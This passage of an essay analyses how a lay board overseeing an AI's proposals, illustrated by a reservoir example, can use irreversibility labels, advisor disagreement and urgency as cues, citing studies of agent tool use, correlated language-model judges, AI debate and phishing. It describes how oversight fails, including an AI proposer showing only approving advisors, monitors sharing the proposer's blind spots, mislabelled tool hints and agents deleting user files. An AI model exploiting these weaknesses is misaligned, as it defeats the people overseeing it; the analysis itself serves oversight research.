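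Software can sometimes make this kind of waiting easy. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user judges the actual result, such as a list of deleted files, instead of guessing what a command will do. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. But holding back file changes won't help once an agent has read a password and sent it to somebody, so the system asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

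### When refusing is irreversible too

Refusing a proposal can also be irreversible. A patient who declines a donated organ cannot get it a week later. If another summer of algae would leave toxins in the reservoir's sediment permanently, at a cost of €3 million, waiting for the trial would be worth €5 million instead of €8 million, so the board should release the microbe now.

The OECD points out that warming continues while emissions cuts are postponed, and that this warming is irreversible. Some people argue for postponing cuts because the science is improving and the money spent on them can't be recovered. The analysis has to include the losses from both cutting now and waiting.

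A board that rejects every irreversible proposal, without asking whether rejection could also allow permanent damage, assumes that the status quo is safe. That is often reasonable when the reservoir is in good condition, but the AI tends to propose drastic measures when the reservoir is in bad condition. Rejecting a sound proposal that would stop permanent damage can do as much harm as approving a flawed one.

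### Can lay reviewers recognise what is irreversible?

Everyone on the board knows that microbes reproduce, but other kinds of irreversibility are harder to recognize. People are poor at judging stocks, quantities that build up or run down over time, such as water in a reservoir or fish in a sea.

In a study published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney asked graduate students at MIT to sketch the emissions that would make the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rise slowly and then level off. Like water in a bathtub, carbon dioxide keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out. Emissions at the time were about twice the rate of removal, so they would have to fall until the two were equal. But 84% of the students drew sketches that broke this rule. Most thought the level could hold steady while emissions stayed above removal. Somebody who believes this will also think that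 a wait-and-see policy is easy to correct later.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In an experiment Erling Moxnes published in 1998, 83 people, most of them professionals in Norwegian fisheries, each managed a simulated fish stock. Each had sole rights to their stock, so nobody had a reason to catch fish before a rival did. They still built fleets that were on average 60% too large and reduced the stock to about 15% below its best level. In his experiments on reindeer pastures, participants also tended to let their herds overgraze the slow-growing lichen, even though nobody else was using it.

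These experiments tested whether people could manage a stock or predict its level. Nobody asked the participants whether an action was reversible, and fish and lichen grow back if people leave them enough time. Still, the experiments suggest which proposals would get past the reservoir board. The board would notice the microbe, but it might not notice fifty pumping schedules that each take slightly more groundwater than the rain replaces. It could reverse any one schedule the following week, but after enough of them the ground might subside and permanently hold less water.

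Specialists also have trouble judging whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original draft ratings. Of the rest, 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and 6 in a more recoverable one. Some disagreements were about whether to consider people who might have seen a change before someone undid it.

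Whether an agent can undo something also depends on circumstances that don't appear in the proposal. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They also used saved copies to restore files that an agent had edited. This worked unless a colleague had edited the same file in the meantime, in which case restoring the copy erased the colleague's work.

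### How often do AI agents do something irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If that is right, a reviewer who refused all irreversible actions would refuse only about 8,000 actions out of a million. This could prevent the worst losses, but unless irreversible actions are unusually error-prone, the reviewer would catch only 0.8% of flawed actions.

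The figure has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They could not always tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long series of small file edits that inflate the total. The researchers also had to judge each call separately, so they would have missed damage that builds up over many calls, as it did with the groundwater pumping.

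Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could establish whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% were unrecoverable. Dividing this figure by the 0.8% doesn't show how much more common irreversible actions are among harmful actions than among all actions, because people are more likely to complain publicly about files they have lost for good than about files they quickly restored. Also, Claude judged what kind of action each call was, whereas Zhong and colleagues judged the outcome. Overwriting a file, for example, looks like an ordinary edit but is permanent if the user has no backup.

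### How a wrong label lowers the catch rate

A reviewer of AI actions often relies on a label to know whether an action is reversible. Many developers connect agents to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool's maker attach hints, for example that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the hints are optional and many makers leave them out. When hints are missing, software should assume that the tool may be destructive, but not all software follows this rule strictly. Makers can also get the descriptions wrong. *Don’t believe everything you read* (2026) explains that even a small mismatch between a tool's description and its code, made without malice, can mislead agents and users about the tool's risks.

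Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft classes for 481 tools. Under their classes, a person should approve the actions of 150 tools. The hints put 20 of those (13%) below the approval line and 41 of the other 331 (12%) above it. Nobody has confirmed the draft classes, and these percentages are the hints' error rates only if the classes are right.

These error rates can show what happens to a board that refuses everything with an "irreversible" label. Let $r_1$ be the share of flawed proposals that are irreversible and $r_0$ the share of sound ones. Let $s$ be the share of irreversible proposals that carry the label, and $u$ the share of reversible ones that carry it by mistake. Then

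$$h = s\,r_1 + u\,(1-r_1), \qquad f = s\,r_0 + u\,(1-r_0),$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$h - f = (s-u)(r_1 - r_0).$$

If irreversibility is equally common among flawed and sound proposals, both are rejected at the same rate, however accurate the labels are. If it is more common among flawed ones, labeling errors narrow the gap between the two rejection rates. Suppose 60% of flawed proposals and 20% of sound ones are irreversible. With perfect labels, flawed proposals are three times as likely to be rejected as sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. With the error rates above, the catch rate falls from 60% to 57%, the false rejection rate rises from 20% to 27%, and the ratio drops to about 2.1.

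Faulty labels can raise the overall catch rate even as the board misses more irreversible mistakes. In the original case, where 30% of both groups are irreversible, the faulty labels lead the board to refuse about 35% of flawed proposals instead of 30%. But it stops only 5.2 of the 6 irreversible ones on average, and the other flawed proposals it refuses are cheap, reversible mistakes that it stops by accident. At the original stakes of €5 million for an irreversible mistake, the rule's net benefit falls from about €18 million to about €15 million. A tester should therefore count separately how many irreversible flaws a reviewer stops.

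This calculation assumes that labels fail equally often on flawed and sound proposals. They may well fail more often on flawed ones, because a common flaw is that the proposer didn't realise a step was permanent. In one case Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because the command interpreter reads that symbol as the home directory. A label based on what the agent meant to do would have described a small deletion.

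If the labels miss half of the flawed irreversible proposals but only 13% of the sound ones, and never mark a reversible proposal as irreversible, the board refuses 15% of flawed proposals and 26% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is below 1, so a refused proposal is less likely to be flawed than an approved one. Even a correct label does not prevent an error if the reviewer approves the action anyway, as some people do with deletions marked as permanent.

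## What does disagreement among advisors reveal?

Knowing that a proposal is irreversible helps the board judge how much it could lose. Disagreement among advisors can help it judge how likely a loss is, because the advisors have done checks that the board can't do. If the university's ecologist reads the technical file and objects, she may have found the river bacterium that the AI's model left out. Even without understanding the biology, the board can see that she objected and the other advisors didn't.

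### Three advisors

Suppose three advisors examine every proposal, and each objects to 70% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones. They judge independently, so among flawed proposals, and also among sound ones, one advisor's objection makes another's no more likely. All three miss 2.7% of flawed proposals (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so at least one objects to about 97% of them. All three pass about 73% of sound proposals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so at least one objects to the other 27%.

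If the board refused whenever any of its three advisors objected, it would stop about 19 of its 20 flawed proposals and refuse about 266 of the 980 sound ones. With a single advisor, it would stop 14 flawed proposals and refuse 98 sound ones. The two extra advisors would therefore stop about five more flawed proposals and block 168 more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if the average flawed proposal does more than about 31 times as much harm as the average sound one does good.

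The number of objections matters a great deal:

| Advisors who object | Share of flawed proposals | Share of sound proposals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 72.9% | 0.04 |
| One | 18.9% | 24.3% | 0.8 |
| Two | 44.1% | 2.7% | 16 |
| Three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 343 |

A lone objection slightly lowers the odds of a flaw, because two other competent advisors looked at the same proposal and found nothing. Split votes of any kind occur on 63% of flawed proposals and 27% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. The strongest evidence of a flaw is a unanimous objection from the advisors.

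Now suppose two of the advisors copy the first. The three then always agree, and together they object to 70% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, as a single advisor would. The board still receives three letters, but they provide less evidence. If 2% of proposals are flawed, three independent objections raise the chance of a flaw to 87.5%, while three copied ones raise it to only 12.5%. When nobody objects, the chance of a flaw is about 1 in 1,300 with independent advisors and about 1 in 150 with copies.

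### Goldman's novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson can have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert. Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records.

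When advisors disagree, a novice will find it hard to use their arguments directly, because only a specialist can check most of the premises. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, the novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are poor evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much.

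Goldman's best-known argument concerns numbers. Most people would side with the view that more experts hold, and he shows with Bayes' rule when they should. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for objections by two advisors, $F$ for a flawed proposal and $S$ for a sound one. The likelihood ratio of both objections together is

$$\frac{P(X, Y\mid F)}{P(X, Y\mid S)} = \frac{P(X\mid F)}{P(X\mid S)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, F)}{P(Y\mid X, S)}.$$

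In the worked case the first fraction is 7. If the advisors are independent, the second is also 7, and the two objections together have a ratio of 49. If the second advisor objects whenever the first does, whether or not the proposal is flawed, the second fraction is 1 and her objection adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower who echoes the first advisor only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing if she is just as likely to echo him when he is wrong as when he is right.

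Before giving weight to a second expert's agreement, a novice needs reason to think that this expert would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake. The second expert might have run her own experiment, or she might have checked the first expert's reasons and found no errors. A large camp can therefore deserve less weight than a small one whose members are more reliable and think more independently. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to believe scientific creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists.

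Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that an opinion is always worthless when it depends on someone else's. If people choose their guru carefully, the size of his following is some evidence that he deserves one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and recommends giving up the search for a way to choose between experts.

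Unlike Goldman's novice, who wants to know whom to believe, the reservoir board only has to decide whether a dispute makes refusal the better choice. It can do that without learning which advisor was right, provided that disputes are more common over flawed proposals.

### A rule for courts

American courts face a version of the same problem. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, judges must decide which scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, thinks this is hopeless, because courts call experts when judges and jurors know nothing about the subject. He proposes that a jury decide, for example, whether the relevant scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. If the community believes it, the law would treat the fact as established.

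Cheng's rule relies mainly on Goldman's question about other experts and mostly discards the question about arguments. It also assumes that jurors can recognise a consensus. Evans, a social scientist who replied to Cheng, would give judges a larger role, with a hearing at which they use this kind of reasoning to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves.

When experts are divided, Cheng's rule returns the question to the jury, and he accepts that the legal system then can't do much better than a coin flip. A court has to find for one side, and in a civil case it treats the two mistakes as about equally bad. For the board, one mistake can be much worse than the other, so it can refuse when experts are divided, at least if the action is irreversible and the existing situation is tolerable. Cheng also suggests that courts might delay some decisions until scientists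 agree, which is appealing for the same reason as the board's trial pond.

Cheng limits deference to questions of fact. Scientists can establish whether people are warming the climate, but citizens decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. The same limit applies to advisors' objections. If the ecologist agrees with the AI about what the microbe will do but cares more about the fish, the board has learned about her priorities, and its members don't have to defer to them.

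### Does agreement track accuracy?

Kurvers and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that, in yes-or-no decisions, people whose judgments resemble other people's tend to be more accurate. They confirmed this with data on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasts and general knowledge.

In the simplest case, two independent judges are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. If $b$ is 0.7, a judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with the other one 66% of the time, and a judge who is right 60% of the time agrees 54% of the time. The more accurate judge agrees more often only if the other judge is right more than half the time. If $b$ is 0.4, the more accurate judge agrees 42% of the time and the less accurate one 48%.

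With this method, the board could compare its advisors' past opinions without knowing how any refused proposal would have turned out. But the method finds accurate advisors, and accuracy is misleading when flaws are rare. If 2% of proposals are flawed, an advisor who approved everything would agree with any one of the three advisors in the worked case 89% of the time, while those three agree with one another only 82% of the time. A board that kept the advisors who agreed most with their colleagues would therefore keep the one who never objects.

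### How laypeople read disputes

In a 2017 paper, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported an online survey that asked Americans about experts' disputes over forecasts. Respondents who had little education or said they knew little about the topic were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias, and the most educated tended to blame the complexity and randomness of the subject. So one board member may see a dispute as a warning, while another may see it as a reason to ignore both advisors.

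In a 2008 paper, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera varied the quality of one expert's evidence and whether an opposing expert criticised it in front of mock jurors. The opposing expert made the jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at spotting the flawed evidence. In signal detection terms, this suggests that hearing a second expert raised the jurors' threshold for accepting testimony without improving their sensitivity to its quality.

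In other studies of this kind that Cheng reviews, jurors could understand the criticism that a study had no control group, but they missed slightly subtler problems, such as an outside factor that could explain the result. Judges in one experiment admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the study behind it was valid. These studies tested whether people could assess the content of a dispute. A board that treats the existence of a dispute as a cue doesn't need to do that, but it does need to avoid refusing everything that anybody criticises.

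### AI advisors make the same mistakes

A board with little money might get its second and third opinions from AI systems, which can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of language models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

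Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A board also can't assume that models from different companies will make different errors. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection.

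Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question in a legal benchmark, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

To apply this to the worked case, we need a correlation between advisors' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 between pairs of language models judging how sentences relate to one another. Suppose the board's three advisors have this correlation on both flawed and sound proposals. The simplest way to produce it is for all three to share one verdict 39% of the time and judge independently otherwise.

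| | Independent advisors | Correlation of 0.39 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one objects to a flawed proposal | 97% | 87% | 70% |
| At least one objects to a sound proposal | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| The advisors split over a flawed proposal | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| The advisors split over a sound proposal | 27% | 16% | 0% |

Correlation between advisors makes flawed proposals that nobody objects to about five times as common, raising their rate from 2.7% to 13%. It also makes a second objection much weaker confirmation of a flaw. A second objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7 if the advisors are independent, but by only about 1.8 with this correlation. The correlation comes from a different task, so the exact figures could be well off for engineering proposals.

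More advisors of the same kind would hardly help. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho$ at 0.39, three models are worth 1.7 and nine are worth 2.2. No number of them can be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested a panel of 32 and got between 1.97 and 2.23 on this kind of measure.

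Researchers disagree about how much variety among advisors helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that neither model family nor style of instructions simply explained the shared errors. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Choosing advisors from different companies is easy and probably helps a little, but the board should not treat advisors from three companies as three independent opinions.

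### Watching two models argue

Instead of counting objections, the board could have two AI systems argue the case in front of it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping it would be harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie.

In an early study with human judges, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments, written by other people, for a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about a text. The arguments did not help them choose the right answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

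The debaters in Khan's experiment could quote the story to the judges, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judges hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and they needed no special training to read it. The reservoir board could check that a sentence appears on page 312, but it would not know whether the sentence was true or what followed from it.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weak language models in place of human judges. Debate beat a single advisor who argued for a randomly assigned answer. When the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was less capable. This last case is closer to the board's situation, since anyone may open the technical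 file.

In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19, on which they already had opinions. Debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI advisor, and people with mainstream views gained more than sceptics.

Almost all of these experiments gave one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so they tested whether a layperson can pick the better side when disagreement is guaranteed. A board that relies on disagreement as a cue also needs to know how often a second system would object to a flawed proposal without being told to, which these debates don't measure.

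### Manufactured dissent

An objection is weaker evidence when someone can hire a person to make it. Cheng points out that each party to a lawsuit chooses its experts from an almost unlimited pool, so a question can look evenly balanced in court even when nearly all scientists agree.

Suppose a bottled-water company profits from the algae and finds an expert who objects to 30% of the reservoir AI's proposals, whatever their quality. When this expert joins three independent advisors, the chance that at least one of them objects rises from 97% to 98% for flawed proposals and from 27% to 49% for sound ones. If the board still refuses whenever anybody objects, it catches almost no additional flawed proposals and turns down about 214 more sound ones out of 980. If the company's expert objected every time, the likelihood ratio for "somebody objects" would fall to 1.

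Asking who pays an advisor helps a board interpret their objection. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He adds that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out. A board can also choose its advisors before it sees the proposal and ignore those who volunteer.

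Proposers can also create false agreement by choosing which advisors the board hears from. Suppose the reservoir AI consults ten independent advisors, each as good as those in the worked case, and shows the board only three who approve. It would find three such advisors for about 62% of flawed proposals. The board would see unanimous support for those proposals, so it would catch at most 38% of flawed proposals instead of 97%. The board should therefore ask how many advisors the proposer consulted, and preferably hear from all of them.

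### Shared blind spots

The board can't use disagreement to detect a mistake that every advisor makes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it compared got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine available.

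Human experts have blind spots too. Goldman worries about biases that affect a whole discipline, for example when researchers competing for funds habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. An outsider would see many experts agreeing but could not easily discover why.

The problem is worse if the advisors resemble the proposer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even when the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama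 model scored 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The selection of proposals adds to this effect. The reservoir AI would presumably not have made a proposal if it had noticed a flaw, so the flawed proposals that reach the board are mostly ones whose flaws it missed. A similar advisor is likely to miss those flaws too. Suppose the three advisors share the proposer's blind spot on 40% of flawed proposals and behave as in the worked case on the rest. At least one of them then objects to only 58% of flawed proposals, while at least one still objects to 27% of sound ones. The advisors split over 38% of flawed proposals and 27% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio of a split vote falls from 2.3 to 1.4.

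## Is unusual urgency a sign of error?

The covering letter asked the reservoir board to decide on the microbe by Friday. Flawed proposals may come with short deadlines more often than sound ones do. If so, the deadline is evidence against the proposal, and the board would have reason to refuse urgent proposals more readily. A short deadline may also make the board and its advisors worse at noticing flaws in any proposal, but that would only be a reason to take longer over urgent ones.

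### How often are flawed proposals urgent?

Fraudsters hurry people because a victim who stops to phone the bank will probably discover the trick.

Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, counted urgent messages among 146 workplace emails. Urgent language appeared in 43 of the 69 phishing emails (62%), which pose as genuine messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and in 8 of the 77 legitimate ones (10%). It was therefore six times as common in phishing emails, a likelihood ratio of 6. This was the highest ratio of the six cues they recorded, while the presence of a link had a ratio of only 1.3. If 2% of the board's proposals are flawed, a cue with a ratio of 6 would raise the chance of a flaw to 11%.

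But the researchers generated these emails with ChatGPT, adjusting their prompts until the cues appeared about as often as in an earlier set of their own. The ratio of 6 therefore reflects what specialists believe phishing looks like, and real phishing seems to be less urgent. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) reports deadlines, expiry dates or other time pressure in 35% of about 500 collected phishing emails, but has no legitimate emails for comparison. Using that 35%, the ratio is 3.4 if real workplace emails are urgent as often as the generated ones, and 1.8 if 20% of them are urgent, which seems plausible for some offices.

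If the true figure is 3.4, an urgent proposal has a 6% or 7% chance of being flawed. Refusing it for its urgency alone would then be worthwhile only if a flawed proposal did at least 14 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

### Do honest mistakes come with deadlines?

An honest proposer has no reason to stop the board from checking, so urgency is a sign of error only because someone who had to hurry may have done the analysis badly.

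Experiments on hurried judgement suggest that this link exists but may be weak. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people sorted true news headlines from false ones with 72.7% accuracy at their own pace and 69.6% under time pressure, so the odds of a mistake rose by about 16%. If hurry raised the odds of a flaw in the reservoir AI's analysis by the same amount, and urgent proposals were rare, urgency would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and would raise the chance of a flaw from 2% to 2.3%. Judging a headline is very unlike modelling a river, so the real effect could be much larger, but we can't infer that from the fraud figures.

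It also matters whether the AI was short of time or only the board is. If the algae bloomed on Monday and the AI had two days to model the microbe, the analysis may well have suffered. If the AI finished its model in March and sent the letter in June, the Friday deadline did not rush the analysis. The board doesn't need to understand the analysis to ask when it began and how long it took.

A real emergency can even push the ratio the other way, because refusing has worse results and so fewer proposals are worse than refusing. For example, a mediocre plan for clearing the algae may be sound when people are falling ill, even though it would be flawed in a quiet spring when the town could wait for a better one.

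### Does a deadline make reviewers worse?

The second claim has better evidence. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, asked 170 people in China, most of them university-educated, to judge 16 short scenarios from online life, half of which were frauds. Half the participants had a time limit on each scenario, set by rounding up the other half's average time. When the others averaged 36 seconds, for example, the limit was 40.

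Even this mild limit cut participants' sensitivity ($d'$) by about a third, from 2.49 to 1.70. These figures appear to be sums of scores for two kinds of fraud, so they are comparable only with each other. The effect was confined to frauds that threatened people with a loss. The time limit made no significant difference when the fraud promised a gain, perhaps because an offer that is too good to be true looks suspicious at a glance.

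A proposal to keep a town's water from becoming poisonous also aims to avoid a loss. If the deadline cut the board's $d'$ by the same proportion, from 1.8 to about 1.2, and the board still refused 6% of sound proposals, it would stop seven or eight of its 20 flawed proposals instead of 12.

A board that judges only by surface features might lose less than that, because it can notice immediately that microbes reproduce. Its advisors would lose more. An ecologist with two days to read four hundred pages may raise no objection simply because she hasn't reached the chapter on gene transfer, so her silence is weaker evidence that the proposal is sound.

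Time pressure may also change how readily people approve, though the evidence is mixed. The headline experiment found no change in how readily people called a headline true. But in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people leaned towards accepting two faces as the same person when they had two or four seconds to compare them, but not when they had six or eight. If boards behave the same way, a very short deadline makes them more likely to approve a proposal, whatever its quality.

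Urgent wording can also influence people who are free to take their time. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports an average susceptibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without. The emails also varied in their supposed senders and other persuasive tactics, which may account for part of the gap.

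A much larger field study points the other way. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees over eight months. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on the two that warned of a suspended account or a stolen password, while 31% clicked on the most successful, a calm notice about a new vacation policy. Two others offered a shared document, and 9.2% clicked on the one that asked the reader to review it as soon as possible, compared with 9.0% on the one that didn't.

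The employees may have seen too many warnings about stolen passwords to believe another. Readers also disagree about what urgency means. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) studied phishing emails that language models wrote for particular recipients. Of the participants who mentioned urgency or pressure as a good or bad sign, 52% treated it as good. One thought a 48-hour deadline added realism, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" On a board with no agreed rule about urgency, the same letter could hurry one member into approval and make another suspicious.

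### Can people learn to use the warning signs?

Before judging the invented emails, Winokur's 30 volunteers studied nine warning signs, including urgent or threatening language, and took a short quiz. They then caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. Those are good rates for people without expertise, but if only 2% of emails were phishing, just 12% of the emails they flagged would be phishing. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the lesson contributed.

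The volunteers relied on the cues. Each extra cue on a legitimate email cut the odds that they would clear it by about a third. A simple statistical program given only the six yes-or-no cues sorted 77% of the emails correctly, compared with 82% for the people who read them in full. This is encouraging for a veto held by someone who does not understand the proposal, although the researchers had built the cues into the emails.

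An earlier experiment was less encouraging. Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis gave 152 people a cartoon about spotting phishing and then 38 emails, half of them phishing, in the inbox of a fictional office worker (*Better Beware*, 2019). Participants identified just over half the phishing emails but left about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, according to *Gone phishin'* (2016), Carnegie Mellon University's account of the results. A second group performed similarly (*Replication*). People acted more cautiously than they judged, so a board might likewise refuse more flawed proposals if its chair asks "should we approve this?" than if she asks "is this flawed?"

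Some of Canfield's participants caught nearly all the phishing only because they suspected everything. She thinks company training often makes people warier without making them better at telling phishing from legitimate email. That can still be worthwhile. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that changing people's bias would bring a greater net benefit than improving their sensitivity. But a board that only needs more caution can lower its threshold for refusing without any training course.

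Laboratory tests probably overstate how well people spot phishing. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another experiment of this type, lists limitations that apply to most such tests: half the emails were phishing, and the participants knew what the study was about and had no time limit.

In the workplace, the gains from training nearly vanish. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Employees in the training groups saw a training page as soon as they clicked on a fake email, and two of the four versions listed threats or urgent language among five warning signs. The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for trained employees than for untrained ones, and no version was consistently best. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may explain much of why the effect was so small. People who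 finished an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than people who received one but didn't finish it, though those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues recorded clicks only on fake phishing emails, so some of the small improvement could have come from employees ignoring more genuine emails too. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, found no improvement from voluntary training. Among employees who received it, 801 clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 among those who did not.

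Bank tellers are a closer parallel to the reservoir board, since a teller can't know whether a customer's story about a grandson in jail is true but can question the withdrawal. AARP (2019), an American organisation for older people, tested a course called BankSafe on more than 1,800 employees at nearly 500 branches. Over six months, trained employees prevented $900,915 in customer losses to exploitation, and untrained employees prevented $54,384. Virginia Tech, which evaluated the pilot, reported that trained employees saved 12 times as much money per participant.

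Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists one customer who avoided losing $500,000 among the results. Without that case, the trained group's advantage in savings per employee falls from 12 times to a little over five, which is still large. The trained group also reported exploitation at four times the rate of the other group, perhaps because they recognised more of it or because they had become readier to report anything odd. We have a rough idea of what the training caught, but we can't tell from the savings and reports how many customers had to explain an honest withdrawal.

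Outsiders can also help without any training. AARP cites research in which scam victims avoided losing money more than half the time when a third party stepped in, though shop employees had warned only one in four people buying gift cards for a scammer.

### Asking for more time

A teller's questions work partly by slowing the transaction down. Since October 2024, British banks have also been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay hurts a fraudster more than an honest payer because it gives the victim time to talk to somebody.

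Delay also lets the reservoir board check the deadline. The board rarely learns anything from a refusal, but if the letter claimed that toxins would reach the taps by Saturday, the board can test the water on Sunday. If a proposer's deadlines repeatedly pass without consequence, the board has a track record it can judge without knowing any biology. That record doesn't prove that the proposals were flawed, but it shows that the claims of urgency were unreliable.

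But if the deadline is real, somebody may be poisoned on Saturday. Refusing a sound proposal would then do far more harm than usual, so the board needs much stronger evidence of a flaw before it refuses or delays.

### Urgent compared with what?

A Friday deadline is short for a decision about releasing a microbe but generous for one about a pumping schedule. The board can recognise unusual urgency only if it knows how long proposals of each kind normally get. Suppose it treats a deadline as unusual when it is the shortest on record for that kind of proposal. With records of nine earlier proposals, an ordinary tenth has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged as unusual. Lowering that chance to one in twenty requires 19 earlier proposals. The board has that many for pumping schedules but none for microbes, so it would have to find out how long other towns or regulators took to decide on similar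 releases.

The cue also loses its value if the proposer uses it freely. In the invented emails, urgent wording appears on 62% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the AI also put urgent wording on half of the remaining proposals, out of habit or because of a template, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. If it marked everything urgent, the ratio would be 1.

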